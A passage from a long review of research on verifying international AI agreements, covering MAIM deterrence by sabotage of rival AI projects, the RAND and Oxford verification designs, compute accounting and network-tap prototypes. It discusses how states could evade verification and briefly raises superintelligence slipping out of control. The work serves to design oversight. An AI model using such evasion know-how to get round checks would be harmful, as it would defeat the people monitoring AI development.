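The shift in research from institutional design to technical readiness is nonetheless the best documented change. In 2023, Trager, Harack and colleagues designed an organization that would certify national regulators, leaving out military AI. In 2025, Harack, Trager and others published a study of verification between states. By 2026, Krawec was examining the IAEA's tools while setting aside the question of an "IAEA for AI", and Ansari was sorting mechanisms by how soon they could be deployed. Researchers still worked on institutional design, as the Oxford submission of May 2025 shows, but they had turned to a more modest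 institution, a scientific panel that governments were already creating.

The focus also appears to have shifted from bodies open to every state to agreements between the United States and China, or among a few countries. Amodo's 2026 article names the two powers in its title, and Koopmanschap and Barten list how each would confirm the other's compliance as an unresolved question. Researchers had already considered smaller agreements in 2023, when Baker drew on American-Soviet treaties and LAION proposed a computing centre for the United States and its allies.

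The change from "safety" to "security" is clear in the names of government institutes but harder to trace in research, partly because researchers use "security" in two senses. One is national security, and CNAS was already writing about AI chips in those terms in January 2024. The other is protection against tampering by a prover, which Shavit's proposal required of chips for technical reasons that do not depend on government policy.

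Of the four, interest in middle powers has the weakest evidence. These are countries with influence over AI but without the resources of the United States or China. They have taken on more of the diplomacy, though. Britain coordinates the network of institutes, South Korea has hosted both a summit and the network, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the UN Panel. Some also have leverage, since ASML is a Dutch company and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need. A country trusted by both rivals might host a neutral cluster for checking training records.

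Middle powers were already active in AI diplomacy in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international AI panel. Most verification designs still treat the United States and China as the parties whose compliance matters. Middle powers could supply equipment, money or a meeting place, but they cannot give inspectors access to an American or Chinese data centre.

Several other explanations could account for the change. One is that the technology improved. Once AI chips had secure enclaves, for example, researchers could work on problems that had been hypothetical in 2020. Another is that the institutional proposals of 2023 had left open what inspectors would look at, and someone would probably have tried to answer that question regardless of what happened at the Paris summit.

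Faster AI progress is another possible explanation. Bengio told the Security Council that some systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. People who expect this will hesitate to copy the IAEA, which took 40 years to acquire its present inspection powers, and will look for something that could be ready soon. DeepSeek's R1, released only weeks before the Paris summit, made China look like a closer rival. That alone could explain more attention to a US-China deal, and we can't use the dates to separate R1's influence from that of the diplomacy.

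Funding may also have mattered, because hardware research needs money for equipment and engineers. Funders may have led researchers towards technical work or followed them, depending on when they made their grants.

The publications are also a poor sample for settling the question, because Maas and Villalobos set out to review institutions, while Koopmanschap and Barten were interested in detecting hidden chips. Comparing their two collections of proposals can't show how researchers across the field divided their attention. Technical verification research began before the Paris summit, so the summit can't have started it, but it may have led more people to take it up afterwards.

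The clearest effect of the retreat is that verification designs can no longer assume US support for an international agency with authority over American AI companies, which the US government has openly opposed since September 2025. That objection does not apply to a method that two governments could operate themselves, using equipment each had inspected, though both would still have to want the agreement.

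## 2025: deterrence as an alternative to verified treaties

A state could also try to restrain a rival's AI without an agreement, by threatening to wreck the rival's projects. In March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would probably make such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

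*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, stay competitive in AI, and rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

### How MAIM works

A state with sole control of superintelligence might build weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone might be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals have reason to stop the project in either case. The process runs roughly like this:

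1. A state watches its rival's AI projects with its own satellites, spies and hackers.
2. It decides that one of them is a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.
3. It warns the rival or begins with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run.
4. If the project continues, the state escalates to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.
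5. A rival that expects all this doesn't make the attempt.

None of these steps needs the rival's consent. In Coe and Vaynman's account, an agreement fails when a state can't safely give inspectors the access they need. Under MAIM, each state relies on its own intelligence and weapons, so states don't have to negotiate a treaty or staff an agency.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that critics therefore apply the wrong standard when they ask whether a victim could identify its attacker. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start a project, whoever the saboteur might be.

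Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description and a recommendation, which confused some of the early debate. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates the claim that states will sabotage a rival's superintelligence project from the claim that this is the safest path available. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default situation and deny advocating attacks. But they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, and building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would add inspections and other transparency measures over time.

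### The conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against a checklist drawn from research on deterrence. MIRI published the essay, by David Abecassis, in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. Applied to AI, his seven conditions come to this:

- The rival can't reach its goal without crossing a red line.
- Both sides understand the line, and the threatening state can see when the rival crosses it.
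- The threatening state is able to sabotage the project and willing to do so, and the rival believes both.
- The threatened loss outweighs what the rival could gain, and its leaders take such costs into account.

Detection must also come early enough for sabotage to work, and the two sides must be able to stop before a general war.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timely detection. Suppose that a rival values sole control of superintelligence at 100, would lose 50 if someone sabotaged its project, and gets 0 if it holds back. The other state detects the project in time with probability *p*. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it attacks and that the attack works. The expected value of making the attempt is then

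(1 − 0.8*p*) × 100 − 0.8*p* × 50 = 100 − 120*p*

The rival holds back only if *p*, the chance of timely detection, is above about 83%. At 90%, the attempt is worth −8 to the rival, but at 70% it is worth +16. A state that could manage only 70% would have to raise the threatened loss from 50 to about 80 to deter the rival, perhaps by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. If sabotage works only 60% of the time instead of 80%, even certain detection isn't enough, because the attempt is still worth +10.

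### What a state can see from outside

Large AI projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading developers need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they would be difficult to put underground. A state can also track purchases and people, but each kind of evidence is incomplete.

| What a state can observe | What it may learn | What stays uncertain |
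|---|---|---|
| Construction and cooling equipment | Someone is building a large data centre | Who will use it, and for what |
| Power supply and heat | The site is running, and roughly at what scale | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases and shipments | How many chips a country is importing | Where they end up, and how many more it makes at home |
| Researchers' jobs, travel and publications | Which projects are attracting talent | Whether they have found a better method |

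AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that MAIM relies too much on compute, chips and data centres. New algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and satellite images cannot show them. When DeepSeek released R1, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

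Arnold describes two kinds of error the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or American intelligence might miss a new model design, and the United States would do nothing until China had won.

Reducing one kind of error can make the other more common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts raise the alarm for 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. Only about 32% of their alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project. If inspections cut false alarms to 1% of harmless projects, about 83% of the alarms would be correct.

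Spies and hackers can sometimes learn what the chips are computing, which satellites can't show. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". But intruders who can read a laboratory's code may also be able to steal it, and Arnold notes that the victim can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Spying therefore involves a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, except that the state being watched never agreed to give access.

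Arnold thinks China may have the easier task now, because at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models and many of them protect their secrets poorly. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, although their many open models reveal something about their progress. Either government could also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

### Where the red line would be

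Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research is a poor red line, because a project might reach it gradually and only shortly before the project became dangerous. Each new model does a little more of a laboratory's work, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A ban would also be hard to confine to automated research, since a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less.

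Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get a plane shot down, but the risk still restrains Russia. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival where the line is before the conflict escalates.

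These are good examples of vague threats that work, but they involve acts the victim would notice. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a foreign jet has entered its airspace, but may not know when AI systems have gone from doing 40% of a rival laboratory's research to 60%. The reply therefore answers the objection that the line is imprecise better than the objection that nobody can see when it is crossed.

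Researchers also dispute how much time a state would have to respond. Abecassis raises the possibility that automated research could lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this process at months to years. If it proved faster, they would move the line earlier and use transparency measures to monitor it.

Abecassis would start with an earlier line, drawn at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Other states could watch these much more easily, but a line there would delay some of the benefits of AI. It would also be much like the compute limits in the treaty proposals, except that one government would announce the limit instead of several negotiating it.

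### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis expects that they would often notice interference and return to an earlier copy of the model, which would delay the project but not end it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be spread across several companies and sites, and an operator can limit the damage by switching off the power.

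Abecassis had also seen tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, and an exercise's outcome depends heavily on what the organizers assume an attack can do.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in a 2025 critique. As Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, because it loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked. In the example with invented numbers, this would bring the extra loss from sabotage close to zero, so the rival would make the attempt even if detection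 were certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a project. A rival would have to spend money and time on protection, leaving less for research. Threats against the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones, and a state that kept fortifying its data centres while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

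This is more modest than the original claim that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". Slowing a rival may still be very useful if governments use the time to negotiate. But the longer a project survives, the more the outcome depends on whether the attacker is willing to use stronger and more dangerous measures.

Hardened or dispersed facilities would force that choice sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Falling compute requirements and training across several sites would make targets harder to find. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting everything would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer less competitive.

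Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to keep AI projects somewhat vulnerable. Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that follow from favouring MAIM. This is in tension with the first part of the strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a laboratory that foreign governments can easily penetrate may also be easier for others to steal from.

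### The incentive to strike first

The RAND authors warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may attack because it has misread something. Arnold adds that if a government believes its rival is about to sabotage its leading project, it may want to disable the rival's weapons or data centres first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why the nuclear case was more stable. There, a first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize reaches

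*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the destruction if it fails, and *I* is the initial cost. Take invented values of 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *I*. If the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth 1,020. If the chance is 10%, it must be worth 9,100. Forces that can survive an attack therefore make waiting much safer.

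In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no such protection. The winner either controls its system and dominates every field, or loses control of it and brings disaster on both countries, so waiting is dangerous in either case. This danger supports the premise that states would want to interfere with a rival's project, but it also makes a calm standoff less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think a known sequence of escalating responses would make such attacks less likely. Rehman and colleagues had called the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence.

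Rivals could attack each other's data centres even if no government adopted MAIM, so a government considering the policy needs to know whether adopting it would make attacks less likely. Publishing a sequence of responses might prevent some misunderstandings, but openly preparing for sabotage would give the other side a reason to hide its projects.

Delaney estimates the probability of the basic prediction in the case where the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would set American AI back at least six months through sabotage. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%.

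The figures are Delaney's judgments, and he points out that the later steps affect the earlier ones. For example, China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Delaney and Wildeford had already argued against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the pair doubted that one country could gain a decisive lead while the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

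### Resilience in place of threats

Some later RAND work contradicts much of MAIM's advice. Mazarr, whose essay was online by February 2026, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single step would give one country control over the rest, and there would be no clear moment to attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and continuing to invest so that neither falls far behind. Both the promises and the investment would depend on making AI projects resilient, including by dispersing, concealing and defending facilities so that a surprise attack would achieve little.

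In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They propose neither trying to win the race nor restricting the pace of progress.

Mazarr's plan depends on progress staying gradual. He concedes that crossing one profound threshold could change how governments see the danger, and a promise not to attack might not hold after that. Hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them from sabotage also makes them harder for inspectors to find and count if the two countries later agree on a limit.

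*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to analyze the race and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. Even hostile rivals have something to negotiate about if they fear the same accident.

### Deterrence still needs verification

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could threaten something else until its rival let inspectors in, but he considers such blackmail unprecedented and expects states to resist it.

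Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add verification later. Early threats would then not depend on verification, provided that spies can see enough at the start to make them credible. The case for starting without inspectors is therefore strongest for very large, poorly protected projects and weakest for small or hidden ones, which inspectors would also struggle to find.

Better verification could make the standoff more stable in a second way. The earlier example assumed that a rival loses nothing by holding back. Suppose instead that the rival fears the other side is secretly building superintelligence, and so values holding back at −20. With a 90% chance of timely detection, its own attempt is still worth −8, so it now prefers to try. Convincing evidence that the other side is also holding back could restore the value of holding back to 0, and the same threat would again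 deter the rival. Delaney likewise concludes that whether a MAIM standoff lasts "depends crucially on verification".

A treaty might also need deterrence, because inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one form of enforcement in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would be unlikely to accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations. Sabotage could be used to stop a violation, preferably after inspectors had confirmed it.

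The same threat could worsen Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a visit could show a would-be saboteur where a data centre's cooling, power supply and computer security are weakest. Methods that confirm compliance without revealing such details would therefore help both a treaty and a deterrence regime.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The Iranian case also shows that force can disrupt verification, since the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025.

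## 2025: verification designs for states that distrust each other

By mid-2025, researchers had listed dozens of ways to check an AI agreement, but a list doesn't show whether a cheater could evade all of them. Two reports published that July described attempts to assemble complete systems. One came from a team at RAND, which had proposed chip licences the year before. The other, by Harack and colleagues, was the study of agreements between states led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

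### Four things to confirm

The RAND team assumes that a state first declares its large data centres and what they have been computing. The verifier then has to confirm that:

- the declared work took place as described;
- it kept to the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- the state has no undeclared ones.

"Large" means thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and the design isn't meant to detect much less than that. A cheater will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors would expose a lie about any of the first three claims 95% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 60% of the time, the system would catch a careful cheater about 60% of the time.

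The team describes six "layers", each a set of methods that covers all four claims. One layer relies on the AI chips, two on devices attached to the chips, and three on people.

### One rule, six ways to check it

Suppose a treaty lets developers deploy a powerful model widely only after testers judge its risks manageable. A state might cheat by deploying an untested model or by swapping in a different version after the tests.

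A chip with security features signs a certificate recording which weights produced which outputs, and another certificate records the test results. If the weight hashes in the two certificates differ, the deployed model isn't the one that passed the tests. The chip also counts its certificates, so the operator can't delete one unnoticed. This layer gives the clearest view of the computation, but the verifier has to trust chips that the other side may have designed.

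Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, avoid some of that problem. Both sides would examine the taps before installing them between servers. The verifier's own secured chips would then check whether the tested model could have produced the recorded traffic. A tap between servers might carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Researchers had not yet solved how to work out everything a cluster has been doing from such samples.

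Analog sensors measure the chips' power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. They can't identify which model is running, so the verifier would also recompute a sample of the declared answers with the tested model. It would then check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity the sensors recorded. Running an untested model would add activity that the declared work doesn't account for.

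The other three layers use what employees know. Under a whistleblower programme, an engineer who helped release an untested version could report it in confidence. Inspectors could interview several engineers separately about which version was released and when the tests ended, then compare their answers. National intelligence agencies could look for the same facts without the other state's permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers.

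Even if all six layers worked, the verifier would learn only that the deployed model had passed its tests. The RAND team treats the quality of those tests as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Hidden faults and rounding errors

A state that designs its own chips could build in a fault that falsifies their records. Inspectors could look for such a fault by taking a random sample of chips, stripping each one layer by layer, photographing the layers with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the declared design. This destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by stripping 100 copies to different depths at once. They would still need to confirm that the declared design contains no deliberate fault.

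Ordinary mistakes are a problem too. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's security technologies. Some flaws can't be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These risks are a large part of the case for separate devices, which the verifier can buy from suppliers it trusts and add to existing chips. But precise monitoring might take millions of these devices, one per chip.

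Recomputation has to allow for the small differences between honest runs that Shavit had noted. One cause is that chips round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The RAND team found six sources of such variation in inference and a remedy for each. Operators can record the random numbers they used, rerun whole batches of questions together, and calculate with whole numbers, which need no rounding when added. Hardware errors are very rare. The team concludes that repeating inference exactly looks feasible. For training, the verifier may have to estimate how much variation is normal and treat anything beyond that as suspicious.

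### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting compares the work a state declares with the work its chips could have done. In the simplest version,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. Take 1,000 chips that run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. The operator declares 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization, this explains about 576,000 chip-hours, and 20% of the chips' time is missing.

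If an operator's declared work accounts for 40% of its chips' maximum computing, its software may have achieved only 40% utilization, or it may have run more efficiently and left time for a secret workload. If the verifier assumes 40% to avoid false accusations, an operator that secretly reaches 50% can hide a fifth of its computing. In practice, utilization ranges from under 1% to about 90%.

The RAND team suggests assuming a high but achievable figure and helping honest operators reach it. The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the power draw, or compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. Some error would remain, and in a large country even a small error matters. In a state with a million chips, a 3% error is equivalent to 30,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days at the speed used in earlier examples.

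### Protecting whistleblowers

Encrypted messages are of little use to an employee whose computer is bugged or whose desk is on camera. The RAND team would therefore require the prover to send relevant staff regularly to an office that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

At the office, an employee could read the employer's declarations on a computer and say whether they are true. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. The two governments would agree in advance on what staff may reveal, which should keep the visits from being used to steal code. To discourage false accusations, the verifier would pay rewards only after independently confirming a report.

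Large projects give such a programme plenty of potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a government could confine a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. It could also send impostors to the office, though the verifier could check names against publications and social media. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it.

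### When six layers are fewer than six

Several mediocre verification layers could together make a very good system if their failures are independent. If each layer misses 30% of violations, three layers would all miss the same violation 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and six would all miss it 0.07% of the time.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases the cheater has a trick that defeats every layer. For each layer still to miss 30% overall, it must miss about 22% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is then

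0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³ ≈ 11%

which is four times the earlier figure, although no single layer has become worse. Adding three more layers only brings it down to about 10%.

Several weaknesses in the RAND design each affect more than one verification layer. A small, loyal team could escape detection by whistleblower programmes, interviews and perhaps intelligence agencies. Network taps and analog sensors both need trusted chips to analyse what they record. The chip-based layer and both device-based layers monitor AI chips, so all three would fail if a state could train a dangerous model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

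The team describes the six layers as "largely independent" and notes that one layer can also support another. For example, a state needs engineers to tamper with its chips, and any of them might report it. This helps against a large operation, but not much against a small one. Nobody has measured how often the layers would fail together, so the 2.7% figure illustrates why layers are worth having but doesn't estimate how well these would work.

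The layers would also be ready at different times. The three that rely on people need little new technology and could start on short notice. The technical ones need research, pilot projects and attacks by expert testers before they are mass-produced. In early 2025, most of the research problems on the team's list had received little or no work.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues chose starting assumptions that make verification difficult. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of speed, that better algorithms will rapidly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

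Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. While the work goes on, hardware in the prover's own data centre would produce short codes, which they call commitments, for the data, code and weights. The prover would later send the encrypted files to the neutral data centre. Like Shavit's neutral cluster, it would check the files against the commitments handed over earlier, run the verifier's tests and release only the result. This would keep the prover's files secret from the verifier and the verifier's tests secret from the prover.

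The secure enclaves in some existing AI chips could produce the commitments. Alternatively, new hardware with this one simple job could sit in the network and make commitments to all the traffic passing through it. Such a device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rivals could make it together in an older factory or test it thoroughly afterwards. By contrast, nobody can check the entire structure of the latest AI chips without destroying them.

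Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, compared with several years for new chip features. That looks like a best case, since they also say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing the network hardware at scale. They mention a few years of serious effort for data-centre rules as a whole.

They sorted possible agreements by whether states could verify them:

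| Agreement | Example | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge | Information about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share resources | AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
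| Regulate data centres | Rules on training or deployment | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Rules on how a weapon behaves | Very limited | Limited |

The pessimism is more about technology and secrecy than about politics. The "yes" for data centres assumes that rivals will let each other inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously. Because the design also covers small sites, this could require a great many inspections.

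The scheme doesn't suit weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. Inspectors can watch a data centre's cables and seal its equipment because it stays in one place, but a drone moves and may have to work without a connection. Examining a drone closely enough to know how it will behave could also show an enemy how to defeat it. For military data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest research on sealed containers that could be moved to undisclosed locations after inspection.

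By June 2026, researchers were defining the whole problem as verifying that computations follow computational rules. A requirement that the deployed weights match the weights that passed the tests is such a rule, because a computer can check it. A ban on deploying dangerous AI would qualify only once someone defined how to measure danger. Defining the problem this way makes the engineering easier to organize, but it leaves the hardest part of many agreements to the people who write the tests.

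### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. The two sides had other disputes too, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

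Science couldn't settle how many inspections were enough, as a hypothetical example shows. If 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a bomb test, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 14% chance. Whether 14% is enough depends on how much a single hidden test is worth and what happens to a state caught carrying one out.

People who oppose an agreement can also use doubts about verification to argue against it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban stressed that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though supporters emphasized how hard that would be. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same argument over secret training runs, with opponents citing every conceivable way to hide one as proof that verification is hopeless.

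He thinks the problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because tools for monitoring an agreement can also collect military secrets, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already pointed out. With AI, an analyst might combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images and hiring records to work out a laboratory's schedule.

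The neutral data centre addresses this directly by releasing only the result of a test, though no design can control what spies learn elsewhere. Daley asks for something similar that he calls filterability, which means the inspected state can itself check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that it doesn't show leaks could be reduced across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

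Another objection is that arms control is the wrong tool. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy, which counting and capping were never meant to control. The 2025 designs partly answer this objection, since they can check how a state uses its chips without limiting how many it has, but they can't make a state willing to accept limits on that use.

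Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that with military AI, too, nobody can measure a model's future behaviour the way inspectors measure missiles. Both 2025 designs mostly avoid this difficulty by checking which model ran and which tests it passed. For a model that picks targets, these checks may leave out what the other side most wants to know, which is how the model will behave.

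### How much confidence is enough

Governments have often settled for none. By the count of Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, which it calls a fragile political choice. The required level depends on the stakes. If a cheater gains *G* when it escapes detection and loses *L* when caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance of detection is above

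*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The required chance rises to 90% when the gain is nine times the loss, and to 99% when it is 99 times the loss. A state that expects permanent dominance from one secret training run might therefore take the risk under any verification system that exists or is likely to exist. Daley likewise thinks a leader with that expectation would have no reason to join an agreement. He considers a more modest one, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them but accept no cap. A missed violation would do less harm under this agreement, so the two could accept more doubt about compliance.

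How quickly a verification system catches a violation matters as much as its chance of ever catching it. A system with a 30% chance of catching a violation each month has a 99% chance of catching it within a year, if each month's chance is independent of the others. But it has only a 66% chance within three months, and by then the training may be over and the model copied.

Raising the chance of detection usually means more false alarms. With 200 data centres and a monthly check that wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors would have about two false alarms a month. The RAND team proposes responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to a closer investigation, more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the chips. States could then accept fairly sensitive checks, because most alarms would lead only to a request for an explanation.

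Governments could settle some of these numbers before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies measure what a device detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

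## 2025 to 2026: prototypes and tests

The RAND and Oxford designs of July 2025 relied on equipment that mostly did not exist yet. Over the next year and a half, researchers built some of the parts and measured how well they worked. Their experiments used a few chips at a time, or simulated data. Most also addressed a fairly simple rule that lets an operator run finished models on its chips but not train new ones.

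### One recomputation system from end to end

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster only answers customers' questions with a certain model. A system that combines network taps with recomputation would check this roughly as follows:

1. Wherever an optical fibre enters or leaves the cluster, a splitter sends a copy of the light to a tap.
2. The tap computes a hash of each packet of data and adds it to a log. The operator keeps the data itself, but can no longer alter it without creating a mismatch.
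3. Later the verifier picks log entries at random. The operator must send the matching questions and answers to a secure checking facility, which releases only the result, like the neutral data centre in the Oxford design.
4. A trusted machine there confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the declared model on the same questions and compares the outputs.

The operator doesn't know in advance which entries the verifier will pick, so any false entry might expose the operator. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) aim to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the cluster through the tapped cables.

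Hashes alone can't do this, because an operator could hide a message in packet timing or headers. Cankaya and colleagues therefore specify a gateway device that erases such signals. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The splitters are passive optical parts, and the two sides generate any random numbers jointly, so neither can choose them. An earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), compares the expected cost of developing a demonstration device to the cost of a small team.

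The checking facility raises the same problem of trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes to solve it by repeating the computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. A related post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, assumes both sides are states with the best hackers in the world. Its standard is that the verifier should very probably catch any evasion large enough to matter.

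Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could add taps to any existing AI data centre, either at its boundary or between the machines inside.

### Telling noise from a different model

The comparison is difficult because two machines running the same model can give different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the most likely next word. The cause is the rounding that the RAND team had described, which varies with the type of chip, the software and the number of other questions the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the software chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

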